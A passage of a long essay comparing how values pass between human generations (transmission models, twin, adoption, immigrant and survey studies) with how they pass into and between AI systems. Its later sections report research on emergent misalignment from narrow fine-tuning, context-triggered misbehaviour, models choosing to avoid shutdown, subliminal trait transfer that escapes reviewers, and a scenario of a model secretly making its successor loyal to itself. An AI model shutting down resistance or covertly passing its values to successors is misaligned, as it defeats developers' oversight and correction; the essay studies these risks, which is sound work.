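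How much the other side would lose depends on why they care about humanity. The third row of the table is a 99% loss for someone who wants as many human lives as possible. For someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and flourish, ten billion people with a secure future might be almost as good as a thousand billion. Panickssery says she wants human descendants to spread over the planets, but a region a billion light years in radius would leave them plenty of room.

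Some people also care about what happens in regions they will never visit. A commenter on her post points out that filling one part of the universe with vegans does not compensate anyone for factory farms in another. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that many people might be horrified if the best use of distant space were to fill it with an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living.

Another commenter objects that people with ordinary values don't want to risk everything they care about to give someone else a small chance of utopia. That risk would be greatest early on, while the AI systems are still on Earth. Later, the systems would control most of the universe's resources, and people would have to rely on them to keep the deal. The essay's requirement of strong evidence of alignment therefore matters just as much to someone who wants only the solar system.

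## How values pass between human generations

How much anyone should trust human heirs depends partly on how much of their predecessors' values they inherit. Hanson compares changes in human values to a random walk, while Garfinkel thinks biology biases them strongly in certain directions. Both argue mostly from broad readings of history. Psychologists, economists and geneticists have measured smaller parts of the process by studying twins, adopted children, the descendants of immigrants and national populations, mostly by asking about politics, religion and family life.

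### The routes from one generation to the next

A girl with devout parents may grow up devout because she inherited a temperament that suits religion, because her parents took her to services, because her friends believe, or because her school teaches the faith. In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman developed a mathematical theory of the routes that don't involve genes, borrowing mutation, selection and random drift from biology. Researchers who use such models call transmission from parents *vertical*, from other adults *oblique*, and from people of the same age *horizontal*. Institutions such as schools, churches and broadcasters mostly work obliquely. A broadcaster can reach millions of people, far more than any parent, so a change in what institutions teach can alter a whole generation at once.

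In a simple version of the model, every adult is either religious or secular and has one child. Religious parents pass on their religion directly with probability r, and secular parents pass on their outlook directly with probability s. If a parent fails, the child copies a random adult, who may happen to agree with the parent anyway. When a share q of adults are religious:

chance that a religious parent's child is religious = r + (1 − r)q

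chance that a secular parent's child is religious = (1 − s)q

change in the religious share = q(1 − q)(r − s)

The last line shows that the religious share of the population changes only if one group of parents is more successful than the other. If r and s are equal, the share stays the same, whether both are large or small.

### Why parents make the effort

Raising a child in a faith takes time and money. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, explain why parents do it by assuming *imperfect empathy*, which means that parents care about their children but judge their children's lives by the parents' own preferences. A devout father wants his daughter to be happy, but he thinks a life without prayer would be a poor one even if she enjoyed it. He is a creator judging his successor by his present values. If he judged her life by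 the values she would come to hold, he would have much less reason to pay for religious schooling.

Parents have more reason to work at passing on their values when their neighbours disagree with them. In a mostly religious town, the child of religious parents will probably pick up religion from someone else, even if the parents make little effort. Secular parents there have to work harder, and this difference in effort tends to protect minority values.

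Suppose religious parents care twice as much as secular parents about having a child who agrees with them, and each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. Let q be the religious share of adults, and let r and s be the chances that religious and secular parents pass on their outlook directly. Children who don't get their outlook this way copy a random adult. With invented numbers, let r = 0.6(1 − q) and s = 0.3q. If 10% of adults are religious, r is 0.54 and s is 0.03, so the religious share rises to 14.6% in the next generation. It keeps rising until it reaches two-thirds, where r and s are both 0.2. The share then stays constant, even though 27% of religious parents' children become secular and 53% of secular parents' children become religious. These are equal numbers of people because there are twice as many religious parents.

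Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2008) extend the model to more than two groups in *Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions*. They find that a population with a single culture is generally unstable, and that the only stable mix contains at least two groups, especially those least tolerant of other people's traits. In this model, a value can survive because its holders strongly dislike the alternatives, whether or not it is good by any other standard.

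The model explains how disagreement can last, but it omits much of what changes societies. Nobody in it invents a new value, and no event changes everyone's mind at once. It also leaves out the effects of genes, which twin studies can partly separate from those of upbringing.

### Twins and adopted children

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up together and the identical ones are more alike in some attitude, genes may explain the difference. The simplest calculation estimates the genetic share of the differences between people by doubling the gap between the identical twins' correlation and the fraternal twins' correlation. Subtracting the genetic share from the identical twins' correlation gives the share due to their common environment. A final category covers everything that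 makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation from Adolescence* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) reviews earlier results for two attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for security, obedience and convention over social change. Social dominance orientation is a preference for ranking groups above one another, with one's own group favoured. In an earlier German sample, authoritarianism correlated at 0.88 between identical twins and 0.60 between fraternal twins, after correction for measurement error. A simple calculation from these correlations attributes 56% of the variation to genes, 32% to the shared environment and 12% to individual experience. For social dominance, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which would put the genetic share at only 8%. Other studies put it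 at about 30% on average, so an estimate from a single sample can be badly misleading.

Conservatism shows a similar pattern. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites earlier research on twins and their relatives in Virginia, in which genes account for 65% of the differences among men and 45% among women. It also cites an estimate of 56% among twins who grew up apart. A further study found that genes made no visible difference before age 20 but did afterwards, perhaps because young adults have more freedom to choose friends and ideas that suit them.

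Twin studies can overestimate or underestimate how much genes influence political attitudes. Parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and if this makes the identical twins' politics more alike, the genetic estimate will be too high. The estimate can also be too low, because people tend to marry those who agree with them. These couples may carry similar genes for the attitude, which makes their fraternal twins more alike, and this genetic similarity can be mistaken for the effect of a shared home.

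Kandler and colleagues tried to correct for this by also studying parents and other siblings. Their sample contained 5,089 people from 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They found that parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through both genes and the home. A further 17% of the differences in authoritarianism came from these two influences reinforcing each other, as when authoritarian parents pass on a disposition to value obedience and also run a strict household. They found no significant influence of the parental home on social dominance. Individual experience explained 37% of the differences in social dominance, compared with 14% for authoritarianism.

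Their results also suggest that peers influence attitudes. Twins shared an influence on authoritarianism that their other siblings did not, and it was negligible at 15 but important in adulthood. Kandler and colleagues suggest that this is because twins discuss politics with each other and have friends in common. Contrary to their prediction, they found no significant growth in genetic influence with age. The study measured each attitude with only four questions, whose answers were not very strongly correlated, and it could not separate the effects of age from the effects of growing up in different years.

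Adopted children provide a more direct test, since they don't get their genes from the parents who raise them. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families*, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) note that more than 100 earlier reports had linked parents' attitudes to their children's. To see whether parents' influence lasts long after children leave home, they studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes they measured, they found that both parents influenced their children through genes and through the home. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home mattered most for egalitarianism and for whether people placed themselves on the left or the right.

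*Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting* reports a similar mixture in the behavior of Swedish adoptees. They were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference when the biological mother did not vote.

These findings suggest that upbringing has a lasting effect on attitudes, but the same may not be true of personality. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of heritability research, quotes an analysis of twins that found "no trace" of a shared family environment in traits such as extraversion. Upbringing may therefore be a better way for parents to pass on their politics than their cheerfulness, though they may still pass on cheerfulness through their genes.

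Even when genes account for much of the variation in people's values, they can also make children differ from their parents. A child gets only half of each parent's genes, and some genes have an effect only in particular combinations, which identical twins share but parents can't reliably pass on. Kandler and colleagues found signs of such combinations for authoritarianism.

### Family resemblance and population change

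One simple measure of whether parents pass on their values is whether their children support the same political party. PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* reports that Peter Hatemi and colleagues analyzed 4,852 parent-child pairs from three long-running American studies, including the Youth-Parent Socialization Study. Fewer than half of the children both knew which party their parent supported and supported it themselves. Hatemi concluded that most parents do not pass on their values.

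The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because children must both know their parent's party and adopt it. If 70% of children know the party and 65% of those children adopt it, only about 46% will do both. Some of the others will misunderstand what their parent thought and support the same party by accident. Children can also leave a parent's party while keeping the parent's values. A son may leave his father's party because he thinks it has abandoned the workers his father taught him to care about.

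Even if all parents failed to pass their values on to their children, that would not show that a country's values were changing. The table uses the two-outlook model and starts with a population that is half religious and half secular. The success rates are invented and count only values passed directly from parents to children.

| Success rate of religious parents | Success rate of secular parents | Religious parents' children who are religious | Secular parents' children who are religious | Religious share in the next generation |
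|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| 30% | 0% | 65% | 50% | 57.5% |

When parents have no influence, you can't predict someone's religion from their parents, yet the population stays exactly as religious as before. It is just as stable when parents succeed in passing on their religion 80% of the time. In the bottom two rows, the population changes by the same amount, even though family resemblance is strong in one and weak in the other.

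The same is true of attitudes that come in degrees. If every child were five points less deferential than their parents on a 100-point scale, the most deferential parents would still have the most deferential children. The correlation between parents and children would be perfect, but average deference would fall five points every generation. Height behaves somewhat like this, since tall parents tend to have tall children even in countries where average height has been rising.

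The right measure depends on what a creator cares about. A mother who wants her own children to keep her faith has lost something if they leave it, even if a neighbour's children join. Someone who wants the faith to survive may not mind the exchange. Hanson's argument concerns the values of future people in general, so the strength of the correlation between parents' and children's values is poor evidence either way.

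Mixing also affects how much variety a population has. If children simply took the average of their parents' attitudes, and couples formed at random, the variance (the standard measure of spread) would halve in each generation. But partners tend to have similar values. Kandler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. With that correlation, each generation would keep 79% of the previous generation's variance, which would still shrink quickly unless something renewed it. New combinations of genes and individual experience both make children differ from the average of their parents, so imperfect transmission may help keep a population varied.

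A population's values can also change because some people have more children than others. Suppose that two groups each make up half the population and pass on their values perfectly, but one has 2.4 children per couple and the other has 1.6. The first group will make up 60% of the next generation. Fieder and Huber (2018), in *Political Attitude and Fertility*, looked for this kind of selection in three surveys, the largest of which covered 152,380 people around the world. In the worldwide data, people at both political extremes had more children on average than people in the middle, and the pattern was stronger on the right. The results for individual countries were inconsistent, so fertility does not clearly push political values in the same direction everywhere.

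### What the descendants of immigrants keep

Immigration changes the society around a family but not the parents, so it helps show how much the surrounding society matters. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, studied how quickly the descendants of immigrants to the United States adopt the attitudes that prevail there. As they explain in a column, *Culture persistence and evolution*, they compared the attitudes of European immigrants with those of the second, third, and fourth or later generations on topics such as religion, family, gender and cooperation.

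Giavazzi and colleagues found that deep personal religious values, some family and moral values, and political orientation moved very slowly toward the American norm. The frequency of religious practice moved fairly quickly, as did attitudes toward cooperation, redistribution, effort, children's independence and premarital sex.

One possible reason is that neighbours and employers can see whether someone cooperates or goes to church, and can reward or punish them for it, while private belief is easier to keep. This doesn't explain why political orientation also lasts, since people often make it public. Parents may put more effort into passing on some values than others, which is consistent with Bisin and Verdier's model.

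Earlier research had mostly stopped at immigrants' children. Giavazzi and colleagues followed families for longer and found that values persisted less than those studies had suggested. The rate of fading can make a large difference over several generations. If half of the gap in values between a family and its new country closes in each generation, the immigrants' children keep 50% of the original gap and the immigrants' great-grandchildren keep 12.5%. If a tenth closes each time, the great-grandchildren still keep 73%. Persistence also varied by country of origin, so no single rate applies to every culture.

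These results show how strong influences outside the family can be, but they provide little evidence about whether values drift in general, because the descendants moved toward attitudes that other people already held. Much of the way of life that a great-grandfather wanted to continue may have disappeared, even if the average American's attitudes stayed the same.

The comparison also has weaknesses. People who emigrate may differ from those who stay behind, and immigrants who arrived in 1900 may have differed from those who arrived in 1970. The great-grandchildren of immigrants have often married into other groups, so some of the change reflects mixed ancestry rather than the loss of one family's values.

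### Whether countries are growing apart

The World Values Survey has asked the same questions repeatedly in many countries since 1981, which lets researchers see how whole populations change. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the answers of 406,185 people from 76 countries to 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds. They put every question on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated the average answer in each country, and measured how widely those averages were spread, since a growing spread would mean that countries' values were moving apart.

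The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and most for those about tolerance and individual freedom. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% for whether euthanasia is. In Australia, the share of people who thought it important for children to be obedient fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. On the seven questions that diverged most, Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

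Those are the most striking cases. Across all the questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, a country's distance from the world's middle answer grew by about 0.003 per round, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. Among 33 countries with data from each of three decades, Jackson and Medvedev found that values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but found no significant change in how far apart they were between the 2000s and the 2010s.

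Countries can also diverge on one question while converging on another. Canada and Hong Kong both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half. Over about the same period, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada, so the gap narrowed from 34 percentage points to 5.

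Jackson and Medvedev found that rich countries tend to have the most distinctive values, mainly because rich Western countries became much more permissive. Neighbouring countries became more alike even as distant regions moved apart. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others. These results count against the idea that trade and global media must bring everyone to the same values. However, Jackson and Medvedev warn that their 40 questions do not cover all values and that the years after the Cold War may have been unusual.

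Hanson discusses the paper in a post called *World Value Drift*, but divergence between countries is different from distance from the past. If every country had become equally permissive since 1981, the survey would show no divergence, even though the change might have horrified people in 1981. The world average might also have stayed the same while countries diverged enormously, if half had moved one way and half the other.

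Repeated surveys do not measure the inheritance of values either. A country's average answer can change because young people disagree with their parents, because the parents have changed their own minds, or because migrants have arrived. Many Canadians who disapproved of homosexuality in 2000 may have approved of it by 2020. Forty years is also short compared with the periods that concern Hanson, so the surveys leave open whether such changes add up over many generations.

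### What everyone shares and what nobody has asked

All of these methods measure differences between people, so they reveal almost nothing about values that everyone shares. If everyone disliked pain and loved their children to the same degree, twin studies would find no variation to explain, even if biology completely determined those feelings. An estimate that genes explain half of the differences in conservatism does not mean that genes fix half of human values. Garfinkel's claim about the biases of human biology mostly concerns what people have in common, so twin studies can neither confirm nor refute it.

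Surveys also tend to miss values that everyone shares, because researchers have little reason to ask questions that everyone will answer the same way. They ask whether divorce is justifiable, not whether it is better for one's children to be happy or miserable. Jackson and Medvedev found that two underlying dimensions accounted for about 81% of the variation between countries across all 40 questions. This suggests that differences in national values have some common structure, which could result from shared history as well as shared biology.

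Surveys also record the values people hold now, not those they would hold on reflection, and they can't separate changed values from changed beliefs. An Australian who came to accept divorce would give the same answer whether she had learned that it helped people escape violent marriages or had become less attached to marriage itself.

The questions also concern ordinary lives, in which people have limited money and little power, so the answers can't reveal the disagreements in extreme cases that worry Carlsmith. Two people who gave identical answers to all 40 questions might disagree completely about whether to fill a galaxy with happy people or leave it wild. An Australian and a Pakistani who disagree about whether children should obey their parents might both want the galaxy to be full of families.

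## How values pass to AI systems and between them

AI researchers can train the same system twice, changing one thing, and ask both versions the same questions. These experiments can show what caused a difference, which surveys of parents and children rarely can. Psychologists can't run such experiments on children, so they study twins and adoptees to find out where people's attitudes come from. Most of the AI experiments use small models or short training runs, and they measure behavior, which is only indirect evidence of values.

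### What AI systems share with people and what they lack

Most current AI systems are built around a language model, a program that learns by predicting the next word in billions of human texts. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters. People express their values in writing when they praise, complain, apologize and take sides, so a model that predicts this writing well has to pick up what people tend to approve of. Developers then teach it values more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they ask people to rate the model's answers and train it to give the kind those people prefer. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them.

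Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains that this process leaves out the internal signals that natural selection has given living things, which steer them toward whatever helps them stay alive. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, and a thirsty one will travel a long way to find water. If a language model's electricity fails, it stops and makes no attempt to restore the supply. A kind of selection has shaped AI systems too, but it favours whatever users find useful. Heylighen therefore expects these systems to be submissive and flattering, and he sees no reason why they would want power.

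| Source of values | Human child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved drives | Hunger, pain, fear, attachment | None |
| Body | Fragile, and needs constant upkeep | Hardware that other people maintain |
| Childhood | Years of living with a few people | No counterpart |
| Language and culture | Speech, stories, some reading | Billions of texts |
| Correction | Parents, teachers, friends | Ratings and written principles |
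| Learning in adult life | Continues until death | Parameters usually stay fixed after training |

A child learns that pain is bad by feeling it, while an AI system can learn this only from text and feedback. Heylighen thinks most human values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without noticing and could not write them all down. Language models still absorb many of these values because they leave traces in what people write, but some leave too few traces for models to learn them, and nobody has a list of which ones.

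### The stages at which values can enter

Training happens in stages, and each can change what a system favours. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) followed a typical sequence in *Alignment Pretraining*. They first *pretrained* their models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material. In *post-training*, the models learned to imitate about two million sample conversations, then learned from 270,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair counted as better.

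Commercial developers often add reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where software rewards successful attempts. Customers can then *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples. Users can also change its behavior for a single conversation with written instructions.

Much alignment research concentrates on post-training and implicitly assumes that pretraining produces a capable system with no particular leanings. Tice and colleagues tested this assumption by changing the text about AI in their models' pretraining data. The web contains many stories about treacherous machines, and a model that has learned from them how AI systems behave might behave the same way when told it is an AI assistant.

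Researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then had the models choose between two actions in each of 4,174 situations, one acceptable and one that would serve a misaligned system, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

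| What the model read about AI | Situations the artificial documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored the content of the questions would choose the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model therefore chose the acceptable action only slightly more often than chance, and the model trained on documents about bad AI chose close to randomly rather than consistently choosing the misaligned action. The documents about good AI had a much larger effect, which extended to situations that none of them described.

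Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good AI. The model that had read about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

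Adding the good documents only in the last tenth of training before post-training achieved most of the benefit, so developers could apply the method to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. However, every question offered just two written options, and a model that chooses well between them might still behave differently when it has real tools and a long task to finish.

### Whether AI systems have values of their own

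Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and accepts that AI systems have some, but he calls them *acquired preferences*. He says *inherent values* grow out of an organism's drive to maintain itself, so they motivate it even when nobody is asking for anything.

Researchers test whether a model's preferences are consistent by having it choose between many pairs of options. A system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A isn't pursuing any particular outcome. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. Those were stated preferences, which the models did not have to act on. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work,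 such as alphabetizing, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and made circular choices less often.

Some of these preferences are hard to explain by what developers rewarded. For example, models avoid tedious work when they can, even though training often rewards them for doing it. They may have learned this from human writing, which contains many complaints about boring jobs. If so, people have passed on a trait without meaning to, as parents often do.

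Other experiments suggest that the preferences are shallower than they look. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as government policies or saving lives in various countries. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition.

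If a model cared about these outcomes, it should have written better for one it ranked highly than for one it ranked low. A panel of AI judges that did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. When the instructions urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models were capable of doing better.

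A model may not have a single set of preferences, even if one ranking predicts most of its choices. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices came from one ranking plus random noise, it would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it examined. The models may be using several rankings, as a person might rank the dishes on a menu differently when hungry than when dieting.

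All this fits Heylighen's distinction fairly well, but the distinction is less reassuring than he thinks. He argues that AI systems will not try to dominate people because nothing in their training would produce the desire. But a system that had acquired a habit of gathering power, from human writing or a badly chosen reward, would still gather it. People who lost control to such a system would be just as badly off, even though its habit had no biological root. The future's value depends on whether acquired preferences last and what they lead a system to do once it has power.

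### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Some acquired preferences are easy to change by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

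Betley and colleagues found no such effect when they trained models on secure code, or on flawed code that the users in the examples had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The flawed code was the same with or without such a request, but the assistant seemed to mean harm only when it hid the flaws. The models had apparently learned more about what kind of character they were supposed to be than about programming.

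*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that was present in a model before any harmful fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of harmful fine-tuning had in common. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning raised the rate as high as 45.4%. On this account, the model could already play a villain, presumably because human writing is full of them, and harmful fine-tuning made that role the default.

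In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning an open model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Researchers still dispute the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that each explanation rests on a different combination of models and training data, so nobody has tested them against one another. The type of misalignment also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things.

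Developers rarely train a model on nothing but bad examples, so these experiments may exaggerate the danger. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that narrow training data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues tried this by training a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest of which were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

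They found the same pattern with code. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation almost always behaved well on standard tests, but when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 22.3% were misaligned. Further training can remove most of this misalignment. After a model trained entirely on insecure code was trained on 10,000 good conversations, only 0.41% of its answers in that format were misaligned, though this was still several times the rate on standard tests.

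Developers can also try *inoculation*, which means adding an instruction during training that makes bad behavior look appropriate, so that the model doesn't treat it as part of its normal character. Anthropic has used this in training its commercial models. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After training, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when the instruction was absent, but did so nearly every time it was present. Many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

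People also behave differently in different settings. A man may be gentle at home and ruthless at work, but his family can guess which situations might bring out his worse side because they understand work much as he does. Nobody would expect a request for a certain text format to change a person's morals.

### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This process, called *distillation*, can pass on traits that aren't apparent in the output. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that referred to the trait, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then showed the same preference. The researchers called this *subliminal learning* and found it when teacher and student shared the same pretrained model, but not between independently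 built models.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, called a steering vector. The shift makes the word "owl" more likely and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internal workings can learn to reproduce those numbers by making the same shift, which makes it favour owls too. In a student with different internal workings, that direction may mean something else or nothing.

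To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and the trait almost completely failed to pass. For some animals, even applying the shift directly to a model did not make the animal its favourite, and preferences for those animals did not pass through numbers either. A shift taken from one model also made a different model's numbers harder to predict.

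Skills can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, but remained far below the teacher. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had not learned to count. Direct training raised the score of the student with the different base model to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

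The condition is less strict than it first appeared. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teacher models that favoured a certain animal. They varied whether teacher and student began pretraining with the same random parameters, trained on the same text in the same order, and had the same size and design. They counted a student as a success if it favoured the animal more than every comparison student. Most rows below are for models from Pythia, a family of small research models.

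| Relation between teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

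Even the lowest of these success rates is much higher than chance, so no single kind of shared background is necessary. But between unrelated models, most students acquire nothing detectable and the rest usually acquire very little.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust even within one model. They saw it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition, but not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions, close to the original model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did find subliminal learning after training all the parameters, though in a very small model.

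A student that names owls more often may not have acquired a preference for them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most of these experiments can't distinguish liking owls from merely having them in mind. The copying is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students pick up related traits along with the teacher's own. It is unknown whether something as complicated as a sense of fairness could pass this way.

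### Why a shared base model matters

Companies often build many products on one base model. If one version acquires a bad trait and its output helps train another, the trait may spread even if reviewers read every example and find nothing wrong. Building the second version on a different base model mostly prevents this.

Preferences can also pass between models in other ways. Tang and colleagues used a form of distillation, increasingly common among developers, in which the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and related models had no consistent advantage. Much of this signal was visible in the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which revealed its preference even when no animal appeared in the text. Other researchers have found that preferences can pass between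 model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

The need for shared background is a disadvantage for a creator who wants its values to survive. A model can still pass on whatever it expresses openly to a student with little shared background, but the student can't fill in the rest from its own workings. Humans and AI systems lack this background, since an AI system has no humanlike brain to reuse when it learns what people feel. The comparison is only suggestive, because no experiment has tested whether this difference matters for moral values as it does for a preference for owls. Still, it is a reason not to assume that human values will reach AI systems intact just because the training text is enormous.

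### Good individual records and a distorted population

The values of a single model can also look stable while the mix of values in a population changes. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) used three language models to play about 1,200 people based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each simulated person, or *persona*, had a background and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The personas held nearly 4,000 conversations on subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and kept a summary of each conversation for the next.

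By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% to 6.4% of the personas drifted from the values they first expressed, depending on the model. But fewer than half had expressed their assigned values at the start. Traditional, survival-minded personas grew from 10.3% of the original population to 18.4% of the final one in the simulation using GPT-4o, and to 39.2% in the one using Gemma, a smaller model. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0% and 6.6% respectively. Some rare combinations of values became more common, so the population did not simply become uniform.

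Background information, such as a persona's age or country, was part of the problem. In a smaller test that gave GPT-4o only the assigned values, the share of personas that expressed them rose from 44.2% to 71%. The models may have relied on stereotypes or habits from training instead of their assigned values. An AI system judged which values each persona expressed, so the figures are approximate.

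This experiment studied conversations rather than successors, so no model learned anything permanent and no persona trained another. It still shows how measurements of transmission can mislead. A developer who checked only whether each system's values had changed since its release would find almost no drift here and would miss the much larger change that happened when the values were first assigned.

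### AI systems as creators

AI systems already supply material that shapes other AI systems. In Tice and colleagues' study, six models wrote nearly 15 million training documents and another wrote the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues used good conversations written by one model to repair other models, and further models graded the results. Distillation makes the influence more direct, because a student model learns to imitate its teacher model word by word.

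In these studies, people still decided what to build and why. Tang and colleagues report that they used AI tools to create data, help with code and comment on experimental design, but not to propose hypotheses or interpret results. A system in this role can pass on its habits without choosing what its successors will value.

In one of Tice and colleagues' questions, a model has to design its own successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The question comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a system called Agent-4 must work out how to align Agent-5 to itself. Human developers face the same problem now, and Agent-4 might find it easier or harder than they do. If it built Agent-5 from its own base model, its traits could pass to Agent-5 through almost any data. If it invented a very different design, it would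 mostly have to express its values openly in training data or probabilities, where people would have a better chance of noticing them.

A system that tried to follow the specification could also fail. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's visible preferences are an incomplete guide to what it passes on. Teachers trained on documents that expressed a preference in the first person held it more strongly than teachers trained on third-person documents, but passed on less of it. So an AI creator, or a person supervising one, would need to examine how the teacher got its values as well as what they are.

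### What creators can check

Developers can examine AI systems in ways no parent could examine a child. They can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation so that one answer does not affect the next. They can also block part of the model's internal activity and see what changes. If they find a fault, they can often go back to an earlier version and train it differently.

Parents raise someone like themselves, so a boy's tears for a hurt friend are good evidence that he cares. Kind words from an AI system are weaker evidence, because it could have learned them from human writing without caring. Parents also see their children in many situations that nobody designed as a test. Developers collect reports of how people use their systems, but before release they depend on the tests they thought of. The fishing-trip question shows how easily a standard set of tests can miss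 something.

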